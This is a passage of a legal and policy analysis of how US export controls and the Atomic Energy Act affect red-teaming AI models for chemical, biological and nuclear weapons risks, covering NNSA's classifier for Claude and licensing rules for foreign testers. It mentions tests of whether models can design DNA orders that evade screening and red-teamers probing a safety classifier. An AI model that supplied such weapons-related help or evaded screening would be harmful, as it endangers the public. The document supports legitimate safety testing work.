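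Anthropic has tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, where the conversations were less clear-cut. It wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news, but another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performs well in real use, but has given no error rate to compare with the 96 per cent.

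Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Anthropic's description of the tool contains a partial answer to Khlaaf's objection. The classifier is part of its system for identifying misuse, and a user who keeps asking how to build a weapon may deserve attention even if the model can't provide useful information. A model might also combine unclassified facts into something more useful than any one of them, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue about biology. Neither point proves that Claude can provide dangerous information, though, and NNSA has not disclosed the results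 that could settle that question. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strong against any claim that the classifier prevents people from getting nuclear weapons, but weaker against using it to watch for people who want them.

Government experts created the risk indicators used in testing by turning what they had learned in a classified setting into something a private company could use. Anthropic wants other developers to adopt this approach. But NNSA's permission to share a document with a company doesn't automatically allow the company to show it to its foreign employees.

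### Who tests for the government?

In October 2024 a national security memorandum from the White House (2024) made this split official policy. It made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The institute was to lead unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the Energy Department.

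NNSA's task covered radiological risks as well as nuclear ones. NNSA had 120 days to start building a capability for rapid classified and unclassified tests. The classified tests could use Restricted Data, the legal category for protected information on nuclear weapons. NNSA also had to set up the technical and legal means to move companies' models securely into its facilities. It then had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, and to test models with and without modifications that might improve their performance.

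The same memorandum also called for classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute were to produce a roadmap for these evaluations, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The Energy Department was also to set up a pilot project with facilities for such tests. Secret information can be relevant to all four domains, although unclassified testing can go much further in biology than in nuclear weapons.

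The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinded and replaced the earlier memorandum. Its public text is mainly about the government's own use of AI and doesn't assign tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks to any agency. It does direct the Energy Secretary and others to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, and these may include joint red-teaming. A classified annex was due within 90 days and could contain more.

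An executive order from the same week doesn't fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order calls for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* notes that it gives CAISI no role.

In practice, the agencies may well continue to divide the work as before. NNSA was testing Claude six months before the 2024 memorandum, so it didn't need that document to begin, and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. But the public instruction assigning risks to each agency is gone, so anyone drafting an export exemption for government-approved testing can no longer use it to determine who should approve a test for nuclear risks.

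NNSA's work with Anthropic also ran into a political dispute. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. A developer would struggle to replace NNSA in a test, though it can replace an outside virologist who drops out.

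The table compares the four domains. Its clearance entries cover access to classified information, and export rules may still restrict foreign testers where no clearance is needed.

| Domain | Main testers | Nationality or clearance needed | Sensitivity of test material | Main obstacle other than knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Developers, outside specialists, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | No clearance for unclassified tests | Ranges from harmless design tasks to confidential answers about pathogens; some government tests may be classified | Hands-on laboratory skill and access to materials |
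| Chemical | Developers, invited specialists and CAISI | No clearance for unclassified tests | Hazardous answers are confidential; some government tests may be classified | Obtaining restricted ingredients and handling them safely |
| Radiological | NNSA and specialists recruited by developers | Clearance for classified tests | Ranges from open information to classified threat information | Obtaining a strong enough radioactive source |
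| Nuclear | NNSA and specialists recruited by developers | Clearance for NNSA's classified tests | Often classified, and may include Restricted Data | Fissile material and specialised equipment |

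## Which export rules apply to biological and chemical tests?

Anthropic sets joint thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the Commerce Department also controls the two together, under one section of the EAR, with one policy for judging licence applications and, for most items, one group of trusted countries. The State Department's munitions list, however, includes nerve agents and other chemical weapons outright while leaving natural pathogens to Commerce. The chemical listing affects chemical tests more than any Commerce rule does.

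### One list for both

The Commerce Control List is the EAR's list of dual-use items. Each entry has a code and at least one reason for control, and most chemical and biological items share the reason "CB". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* sets out what CB covers. The biological items include human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, and related genetic material. The chemical items include precursors, the ingredients someone could use to make a chemical warfare agent. CB also covers production equipment, toxic gas detectors and some software.

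Tests involve information, so the technology entries matter most. One entry covers how to produce or dispose of the listed pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors. Others cover how to develop, produce or use the equipment.

Chemistry also has its own technology entry, which covers know-how about plants that make precursors. This includes plant design, choice of equipment, staff training and "consultation on specific problems" at such a plant. A long exchange in which a model helps a red-teamer solve a production problem looks a lot like consultation, so a chemical transcript may fit the list more closely than a biological one.

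Some hazardous answers are harder to classify under the export rules. For example, Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA orders that get past screening. Advice on evading screening isn't obviously about production, although the DNA sequence itself might be. Another entry covers software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. It could become relevant if a test connected a model to such a machine.

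### What Australia Group membership changes

Exporters need a licence to send most CB items to any destination outside the Australia Group, whose members agree on common lists and then control exports under their own laws.

This arrangement is fairly new for biology. Until December 2023 a laboratory needed a licence to share controlled know-how about a listed pathogen, even with a Canadian. Some chemical precursors had not needed a licence within the group since at least 1999, according to the Federal Register (1999). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) explains that the bureau changed the rule for biology because the group's 43 members, including the United States, have effective controls of their own. In 2021 the bureau approved about 1,000 applications to export these items to member countries and denied none.

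Those figures cover physical samples as well as information, and exporters who expect a refusal may decide not to apply. Still, a process that approves a thousand applications and refuses none probably isn't stopping much. For most of the biological list, the government has already accepted that sharing with people from these countries carries little risk, which is a large part of the case for a testing exemption.

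The laboratory needs a licence for a colleague from outside the group, such as a Chinese or Israeli citizen, and BIS decides case by case. It refuses if the export would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. For both kinds of weapon, it considers factors including the stated use, the record of the recipient's country, the reliability of the people involved and their ability to keep the item secure. A laboratory with named evaluators and good security could make a decent case on most of these factors, but the evaluator's nationality might still decide the outcome. BIS's general policy is to deny licences for Russia and Belarus.

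### Ricin, saxitoxin and the chemical treaty

Ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which some algae produce, don't get this favourable treatment. Exporters need a licence to send either toxin, or the know-how to make it, to any country, including Canada, Britain and Australia. Commerce lists both with the biological items because they are poisons from living things, and the treaty that bans biological weapons also covers toxins. But the Chemical Weapons Convention lists them too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave that as its reason for leaving them out of the 2023 change.

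In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues' article, a Canadian writes prompts that ask about making ricin. If the prompts contain controlled know-how, the laboratory needs a licence to discuss them with her. It would not need one under the EAR if she were writing about producing Nipah virus, which the article also mentions. Even an exemption limited to biology would have to address the Chemical Weapons Convention from the start, because that treaty covers ricin.

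The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules. Roughly, Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, Schedule 2 those with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in large quantities. The eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)* gives the American rules on trade in them. An exporter needs a licence to send Schedule 1 chemicals to another member state and may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members. To send Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, the exporter needs either a licence or a certificate from the importing country's government about their use.

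Nearly all of these rules concern substances. Before licensing a shipment of ricin, for instance, BIS checks that the receiving country will have no more than one metric ton of Schedule 1 chemicals, a limit that can't sensibly apply to a transcript. Only one entry covers technology. It requires a licence for exports to countries outside the convention, except Israel and Taiwan, and BIS considers applications case by case. Almost every country has joined the convention, so this requirement will affect few evaluators.

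The convention restricts trade only in the chemicals themselves, so BIS may also be able to lift the licence requirement for ricin know-how used in testing without breaking the treaty. It currently applies the strict rule to both the chemicals and the know-how.

### Weapons on the munitions list

The current Commerce rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention names only two Schedule 1 chemicals, ricin and saxitoxin. In 1999 Commerce controlled five, and according to the Federal Register, American law treated all the others as defence articles. Information about how to make those other chemicals is therefore ITAR technical data.

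These weapons are in Category XIV of the US Munitions List. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) revised the category, which covers toxicological agents, including chemical agents, biological agents and associated equipment. The University of Alabama's guide for its researchers, *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals*, reproduces much of the list. The chemical part names nerve agents, blistering agents, incapacitating agents and some of their closest precursors. Its last entry covers any other chemical warfare agent adapted for use in war.

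The biological part is narrower and excludes ordinary pathogens, however dangerous. It covers a dozen named organisms and toxins only when they have genetic modifications likely to help them survive outdoors or defeat detection, immunity or treatment. The category also includes agents from the Commerce list that someone has physically prepared in ways likely to make them more effective as weapons.

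If a tester asks a model how to grow a natural pathogen, any controlled information in the answer will usually come under the Commerce Department's rules (the EAR), but controlled information on how to make a well-known nerve agent will come under the State Department's (the ITAR). Biological tests at Anthropic's threshold for known weapons (CB-1) can often stay within the EAR, while those at its threshold for new weapons (CB-2) are more likely to produce ITAR data. Chemical tests can produce ITAR data at either threshold.

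New designs are hard to classify in both fields. Urbina and colleagues never made the toxic molecules that their software proposed, and it is unclear whether a molecule that exists only as a design can count as "adapted for use in war". The biological part has no such open-ended entry, so a design based on an organism that neither department lists might fall outside both sets of item controls.

Category XIV also covers some protective equipment, detection systems and vaccines that the Defense Department has paid for. The defence specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 may therefore know controlled information about protection as well as weapons.

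Bloomfield and colleagues report that the ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out information about biological agents. This is probably because the exemptions are meant to speed up military trade between allies, and none of these countries may lawfully have biological weapons. They may not lawfully have chemical weapons either, so a laboratory should assume that it needs the State Department's authorisation for chemical technical data too, unless its lawyers find an exemption that plainly applies.

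The table lists what a laboratory would generally need before showing a foreign colleague an answer that contains controlled information, if no exclusion for public information or research applies.

| Subject of the answer | Regulations | Colleague from Canada, Britain or Australia | Colleague from outside the Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing most listed pathogens and toxins | EAR | No licence | Licence |
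| Producing most listed chemical precursors | EAR | No licence | Licence |
| Producing ricin or saxitoxin | EAR | Licence | Licence |
| Pathogens modified or prepared as weapons | ITAR | DDTC authorisation | DDTC authorisation |
| Nerve agents and similar weapons | ITAR | Almost certainly DDTC authorisation | DDTC authorisation |

### An exception for governments

Where the EAR require a licence, a laboratory working with a foreign government may be able to use License Exception GOV instead. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as a way to send controlled technology to foreign agencies that are working with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. The text of the exception, in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, permits less than their summary suggests.

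One part of it concerns American programmes with foreign governments. An exporter can use this part only with a contract from a US agency and that agency's written authorisation. Even then, the exporter cannot use it for items that Commerce controls for CB reasons or under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which rules out the material at issue here.

A more promising part covers exports to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use on their own territory. These are listed allied governments plus Singapore and Taiwan. The British AI Security Institute could probably qualify as a government agency, but a British consultancy or university could not. This part excludes items controlled for nuclear reasons and anything on a list of exclusions taken from another licence exception. A laboratory would have to check that list before sending anything.

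US agencies have more freedom than companies. They can export items for their own official use, or to carry out a lawful programme with a foreign government. CAISI might therefore be able to pass test material to its British counterpart when a company couldn't. A company with a contract from a US agency can also transfer technology if the contract provides for it. But developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and it isn't clear that they are contracts of this kind.

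The exception also covers international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Foreign inspectors may look at American equipment and hear controlled technology explained, if everyone protects confidential business information. This is a useful precedent for AI testing, though inspecting a chemical plant is not much like testing a chatbot. Commerce has already given foreign experts standing permission to learn sensitive chemical know-how so they can check whether anyone is misusing it.

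### Rules about purpose

The EAR's controls on listed items depend on what the information is about, but other EAR rules depend on how someone will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires an exporter to have a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one, if she knows that someone will use it to design, make or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world.

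CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that these "catch-all" controls date from the early 1990s and that similar ones apply to nuclear uses and missiles. Under the rule, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and an exporter can't escape the rule by deliberately not asking. If a transaction looks suspicious, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. BIS can also tell a company that a particular export needs a licence.

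This rule should rarely be a problem for a well-run test, because a laboratory that has checked its evaluators has no reason to think they will use its material for a weapon. The rule is also a good reason for laboratories that haven't checked their evaluators to do so.

The ban on support by US persons worries testers more, because it applies to what they do, even if they export nothing. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars US persons from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere without a licence. It also covers nuclear explosive devices, except in listed countries, and missiles in certain countries. A further provision covers whole plants outside the Australia Group that make chemical precursors, but the rule doesn't mention radiological weapons.

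CSET notes that "US person" in this rule includes anyone in the United States, not only citizens and green-card holders. A Canadian virologist in San Francisco is therefore a US person when she writes a prompt, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her a controlled answer. CSET also points out that the ban can apply even when all the information involved is published or open source, because it controls the person's activity and not the information. Testers therefore can't rely here on the exclusion for published information that applies elsewhere in the EAR.

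### Does testing count as support?

The definition of support is broad and includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the banned activities. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an American on an AI safety team who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They argue that she hasn't broken the rule, because testing a system to find out what it can do is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and a good-faith effort to prevent misuse doesn't assist or benefit anyone making one.

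This seems the better reading, because the rule bans support for a weapons activity and a properly run test involves none. The tester isn't making a weapon or working for anyone who is. It would also be strange if a rule against biological weapons stopped people from finding out whether a product helps to make them.

But the wording leaves some room for doubt. The rule bans "design", and a red-teamer may ask a model for something that looks very much like a design. "May assist" is also a low standard. CSET says the rule already forbids an American from using an AI model to develop a new biological weapon. The first few pages of that person's transcript could look the same as a red-teamer's. Their purposes differ, but a researcher who could go to prison may not want to depend on a prosecutor's view of her purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case in which the government has pursued a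 tester under this rule, but they worry that uncertainty alone could deter people from testing.

They therefore want BIS to confirm that genuine biosecurity tests need no licence under the US-person rule. Applying for a licence would be odd, because the laboratory would be asking for permission to support a weapons activity while arguing that it isn't supporting one.

A new licence exception wouldn't solve the problem either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License Exceptions* explains that exceptions remove only some of the EAR's general prohibitions. The rule on chemical and biological end uses allows no licence exceptions, and neither does the US-person rule for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An exception could let a laboratory share a controlled answer with a foreign colleague, but it couldn't settle whether the person who obtained the answer had supported a weapons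 programme. BIS would have to issue guidance or amend the rule to settle that.

Testers may have an additional argument for chemical tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published a definition of "chemical weapon" that excludes toxic chemicals intended for purposes the convention permits, including research and protection, subject to limits on type and quantity. If that definition also applies to the US-person rule, it would support the view that research to prevent chemical attacks isn't work on a chemical weapon.

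But BIS can't give complete reassurance on chemistry, because its US-person rule doesn't apply where another department already requires a licence for the activity or prohibits it. For nerve agents, that department may well be State. CSET explains that the ITAR separately require Americans to get authorisation before helping or training a foreign person to develop, make or use a defence article, even when the technology isn't controlled. A chemist who explains to a foreign colleague why a model's answer would work might be giving that kind of help. DDTC would also need to say whether its rule covers good-faith testing.

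### Extending a biological exemption to chemistry

A biological exemption from the Commerce Department's rules could cover chemistry mostly by adding a few entries, because pathogens, toxins and precursors already share a technology entry. Drafters would have to add the entries for know-how about precursor plants and chemical equipment, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's own technology entry. They would also have to keep the list up to date. For example, BIS had to correct references to ricin and saxitoxin throughout its rules after giving a related toxin its own entry (Federal Register, 2024).

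Most of the conditions could stay the same. The one obvious addition is a limit on sharing with nationals of states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even that might be unnecessary, because Bloomfield and colleagues already suggest restricting a biological exemption to people from specified low-risk countries.

The State Department's part is harder to postpone for chemistry than for biology. If only Commerce acted, a biological exemption could still help with tests involving ricin or saxitoxin and with colleagues from outside the Australia Group. A chemical exemption from Commerce alone would cover most of the ingredients of a nerve agent but not the agent itself, which would be the subject of a serious test. The State Department's DDTC might reasonably want tighter security for a complete production method than for a fragment of one. That would be a new condition, but it would make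 just as much sense for a pathogen modified as a weapon.

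## Which rules apply to nuclear and radiological tests?

Exempting nuclear tests from both BIS and DDTC rules still wouldn't let a laboratory show a foreign colleague the most sensitive answers, because neither agency controls them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts sharing information about how to design nuclear weapons and produce the material inside them, even with Americans, and the Energy Department decides who may see it. The department also has its own export rules for unclassified nuclear know-how. BIS and DDTC control the rest, mainly information about equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses and about the effects of nuclear explosions.

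Radiological tests raise almost the opposite problem. American law controls dangerous radioactive material closely, but few rules cover the know-how for spreading it.

### Information that is secret from the start

The information that the Act protects is called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

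As Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data has that status from the moment someone produces it, so specialists call it "born classified" or "born secret". Most other government secrets are classified by an official's decision. Restricted Data doesn't have to belong to the government. Quist points out that a private person could create it and then have no right to possess it, for lack of a security clearance. An AI laboratory could end up in the same position if its model wrote an answer containing Restricted Data to a company server.

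The definition, read literally, covers much of ordinary reactor physics, so the department publishes presumptions about what is secret. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. Basic science, most information on civilian power reactors, general descriptions of production processes and the generic effects of nuclear weapons are presumed unclassified. These presumptions are only starting points, but they suggest that a laboratory's textbook question about fission should be unclassified, while a scoring guide that describes a critical production step in detail may be Restricted Data, even if the model failed the question.

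Published information is usually outside the scope of the EAR, but publication doesn't automatically remove it from the scope of the Atomic Energy Act. Leaked Restricted Data remains Restricted Data until the government declassifies it, though the Department of Energy will consider doing so if the leak is credible enough. Publicity matters more when the department decides whether to classify new information, because one of its criteria is whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would undermine the classification system's credibility.

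The rules also limit what experts can say. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. If a model repeats a claim from an obscure website, a weapons scientist with access to the secret answer can't tell an engineer who lacks a clearance whether the claim is true. A laboratory that recruits former government specialists, as OpenAI did in 2024, may therefore find that its best-informed experts have the least freedom to grade the results.

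### Who may see it, and the penalties

Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance and a need to know. Companies can also apply for permits to use some Restricted Data in civilian work, but under the Code of Federal Regulations these permits don't cover the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. An AI company therefore couldn't use one to read a model's answers about weapon design.

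Access is even more limited for foreign governments. Quist notes that the United States may exchange Restricted Data with other nations only as one section of the Act allows. A foreign employee's good character or useful skills don't qualify them for access under that section.

The penalties depend on what the person intended or had reason to expect. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who discloses it with "reason to believe" it will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. These penalties apply whether or not the person had the data lawfully.

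A tester who warns her employer about a dangerous answer clearly intends no injury. If she sends the answer to a foreign government's testing body, it is harder to argue that she had no "reason to believe" it would give a foreign nation an advantage, and the offence makes no exception for allies. A prosecution over a good-faith test still seems unlikely, but the laboratory's lawyers wouldn't want to rely on that.

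### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The government has usually managed to restrict privately produced nuclear information without going to court. Quist recounts that in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment at the commission's request.

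In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb worked. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out the design from information he could collect publicly. The magazine refused to withhold the article, and the government sued to stop publication. The government conceded that nuclear science in the article was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

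Federal district judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things as they are until the court decides the case. Before it could decide, other people published essentially the same information, the government dropped the case, and the court lifted the injunction. According to Quist, this was the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that wouldn't comply.

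*United States v. Progressive* therefore left the main questions open. No appeal court decided whether the government can constitutionally treat a private person's own work as secret from birth, when a new combination of public facts becomes Restricted Data, or what a writer must know to be guilty of disclosing Restricted Data. The case shows that the government can persuade one judge to temporarily block a detailed account of a hydrogen bomb, but it is weak authority for anything broader.

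### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton University, think a chatbot's answer could be Restricted Data. The Act's definition of the term doesn't depend on who produced the information or where it came from. If Morland's article could be Restricted Data because of how he combined public facts, so could an answer that combines them the same way. The developer would then have communicated the data to the user.

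They extend the argument to the model itself. If a model's weights are public and someone can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be Restricted Data too. With a closed model, the company can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. This matters for export rules because a British evaluator might receive Restricted Data through the answers alone.

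Zhang and Henderson also suggest that developers have made "reason to believe" easier to prove by warning publicly that future models could pose nuclear risks. Judge Warren seemed to infer the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article, and a court might conclude from these warnings that developers knew what their models could reveal. That would penalise the companies that speak openly about the risk. The argument also applies better to public release than to testing, because a developer that shows an answer to three vetted colleagues has much less reason to expect harm than one that offers the model to everyone.

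Their claim about liability goes further than the evidence supports. They see a "high chance" that a developer would be liable for an answer built from public sources, but the only court ruling they cite was preliminary, as they acknowledge. They also don't discuss a safeguard in the Energy Department's rules. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register without revealing the secret. According to Quist, the department first used this procedure in June 2001, for information on a laser method of separating isotopes.

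A model's answer in a company's own test seems to be privately generated, so on one reading it isn't Restricted Data without the signature of one of those two officials. But under the same rules, new information within the definition is presumed classified until the department decides otherwise, and an answer that matches an existing secret may not count as new. Quist rejects the idea that a signature is needed, arguing that the Act itself makes information Restricted Data and gives officials power only to declassify it. If he is right, the signature confirms that the answer was already Restricted Data.

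I would be wrong for a laboratory to bet on the first reading when the penalty is prison.

A cautious company would treat a suspicious answer as secret, stop circulating it and call NNSA. But a company that tests under an NNSA contract may lose the protection of the written decision, because the department's example of privately generated information is work done outside a government contract.

The written rules may also expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May 2026, would make them expire in July 2031 unless the department renews them. It was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the department received significant objections. If the written rules lapsed, the presumptions and the written-decision procedure would end, but the Act's definition and penalties would remain.

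### The First Amendment objection

A law that makes people's own ideas secret as soon as they have them is in tension with the constitutional right to free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a proposal to classify dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. They conclude that courts would treat it as a "classic prior restraint", an order that blocks speech in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, so the government has to show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

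Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a language model to create, though the model has no speech rights of its own. If so, a developer or researcher could raise a First Amendment objection to an order not to publish a model's answer to a nuclear question. People can object to export licence requirements on the same ground. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, an academic challenged the ITAR's licence requirement for his encryption software, and a district court agreed that it restricted his speech. The later proceedings left no binding precedent.

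The objection is strongest for a researcher who wants to publish a general finding, such as that a model has become dangerously good at nuclear questions. It is weaker for a working weapon design, where the government would have about as clear a case of irreparable harm as possible. It also gives little practical help to a laboratory that wants to share an answer privately, because the laboratory would have to defend its right to do so in public, and at some expense, even though it agrees that nobody besides the colleague should see the answer.

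### Unclassified know-how and Part 810

Much sensitive nuclear information is unclassified. The Energy Department's export rules for it (10 CFR Part 810) cover help with producing special nuclear material and with developing, building and running reactors. They define the controlled technology to include both technical data and assistance, such as training or consulting. A model's answer could be technical data, and a specialist who explains it to a foreign colleague could be giving assistance.

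Part 810 excludes public information and the results of fundamental research, but the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* warns that an unpublished analysis of public information may still fall under the rules. The department does not explain how much analysis is enough to bring public information under them. Just Security and Bloomfield and colleagues had to argue for a similar view of the EAR and the ITAR, whereas for Part 810 the agency has stated it directly.

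The department has given advance permission, called a general authorisation, for transfers to many countries. The exporter doesn't have to apply but must report the transfer afterwards. The Department of Energy (2026) counted 51 such destinations after adding Thailand in April, and its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) had added the Philippines and Singapore the previous November. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that a listed country needs a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and must raise no other policy or security concerns. China and Russia have such agreements but aren't on the list.

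The general authorisation leaves out the subjects that matter most when testing a model for nuclear weapons risks. Uranium enrichment, reprocessing of spent fuel and heavy water production all need a specific authorisation, whatever the country. Suppose a Canadian nuclear engineer works at the laboratory in San Francisco. The laboratory can show her a model's unpublished answer about operating a power reactor and file a report, but it must apply to the Energy Department before showing her one about enrichment.

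If the engineer is an Indian citizen, the laboratory needs a specific authorisation for either answer, because India isn't on the list. The department has a general authorisation for employees from unlisted countries, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* limits it to people with unescorted access at a facility that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed. An Indian engineer at an American power station can therefore see reactor information that the same engineer, working as a safety tester at an AI company, can't see without a specific authorisation. The department wrote the rule for power stations, where it relies largely on the commission's own vetting, and AI laboratories have no equivalent vetting.

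The Energy Department's deemed export rule treats people with more than one nationality differently from both Commerce's and State's. The department considers every country where the person currently holds citizenship or permanent residency, but generally ignores a citizenship she has formally renounced. The same Canadian, formerly Indian, could count as only Canadian for Commerce and Energy, but as both Canadian and Indian for State.

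The Secretary of Energy can grant a specific authorisation only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting Commerce, Defense and the NRC. The Secretary must also find that the activity won't be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Most of the factors listed for this decision concern the recipient country: its treaties, its inspections and how much the technology would add to its existing nuclear capability. These factors suit the sale of a reactor better than a conversation with one evaluator, but a final catch-all factor would let the Secretary consider the purpose of a test.

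A Part 810 authorisation cannot cover classified information, so testers cannot use one to share Restricted Data. It also cannot cover an activity if the exporter has reason to know that someone intends it to help design or test a nuclear explosive. That shouldn't stop a genuine safety test, which has the opposite purpose.

A testing exemption from BIS probably wouldn't free tests from the Energy Department's Part 810 rules. Those rules don't apply to exports that Commerce, State or the NRC has authorised, but the EAR leave technology for producing special nuclear material to the Energy Department.

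### What is left for the other agencies

The NRC's export rules, Part 110, matter little to a test of what information a model can provide, because they cover nuclear equipment and material, and a transcript is neither. Part 810 generally covers nuclear know-how.

BIS controls know-how about dual-use equipment, such as certain machine tools, measuring instruments and electronics that a weapons programme could use. A model's advice on making such equipment could be EAR technology even without any mention of a weapon. A separate catch-all rule, similar to the one for chemical and biological weapons, covers nuclear explosives and certain other sensitive nuclear work but exempts a list of friendly countries.

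Under the ITAR, the State Department controls articles related to nuclear weapons in Category XVI of the munitions list. The category includes tools for simulating the conditions that a nuclear explosion creates and their effects. A red-teamer who asks a model to write such a simulation could therefore produce ITAR technical data even if the test doesn't involve weapon design. But the ITAR don't apply to information that the Energy Department or the NRC already controls under the Atomic Energy Act, so an ITAR exemption would cover only a small part of AI testing for nuclear risks.

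Many of these lists are based on those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments set up after India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its 48 members agree on one list of specifically nuclear items and another of dual-use items. The United States applies the nuclear list mainly through Parts 110 and 810, and the dual-use list through the EAR. BIS requires no licence to export most dual-use nuclear items to the group members on its own country list, much as it does for Australia Group members in biology and chemistry.

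Part 810 does not base general authorisation on membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines have general authorisation but are not members, and China is a member without general authorisation. An exemption for testing that defined trusted nationalities by membership of the group would therefore not match the Energy Department's list.

### Sharing nuclear secrets with Britain

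Britain has access to American nuclear information that it could not get through an export licence. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow the exchange of weapon design information with allies that had already made substantial progress in building atomic weapons. Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement that July. Under it they exchange classified information on nuclear weapons and naval reactors, and can transfer certain materials and equipment. They amended the agreement in 2024 so that the provisions on transfers no longer need periodic renewal.

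The agreement covers exchanges between governments, through people and channels each side has approved. NNSA might be able to show an answer containing Restricted Data to a cleared specialist at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. An AI company couldn't rely on the agreement to show the same answer to a British employee, however senior, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute wouldn't qualify merely because they work for the British government.

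Joint nuclear tests of AI models would fit reasonably well with the agreement's defence purposes and might need no new export rule. The two governments would have to decide that the agreement covers AI testing, and then admit the right people. Evaluators from Japan or Germany couldn't use the weapon-design provision on the same terms, because those countries have no nuclear weapons. The Act has other provisions for military cooperation with allies, but they allow much less information to be shared about how weapons work.

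### Radiological weapons

Much of the law described so far doesn't cover radiological weapons. Part 810 concerns special nuclear material and reactors, and its list of activities doesn't mention the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. The rule expressly excludes making medical isotopes if the process involves no special nuclear material. The EAR's rules on weapons end uses don't cover radiological devices either.

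Rules on the material are much stricter. The NRC and the states license people who hold dangerous radioactive sources in the United States, and Part 110 requires a specific licence to export the most dangerous ones. This priority is sensible because good instructions are of little use without a source, and someone with a strong source may need few of them.

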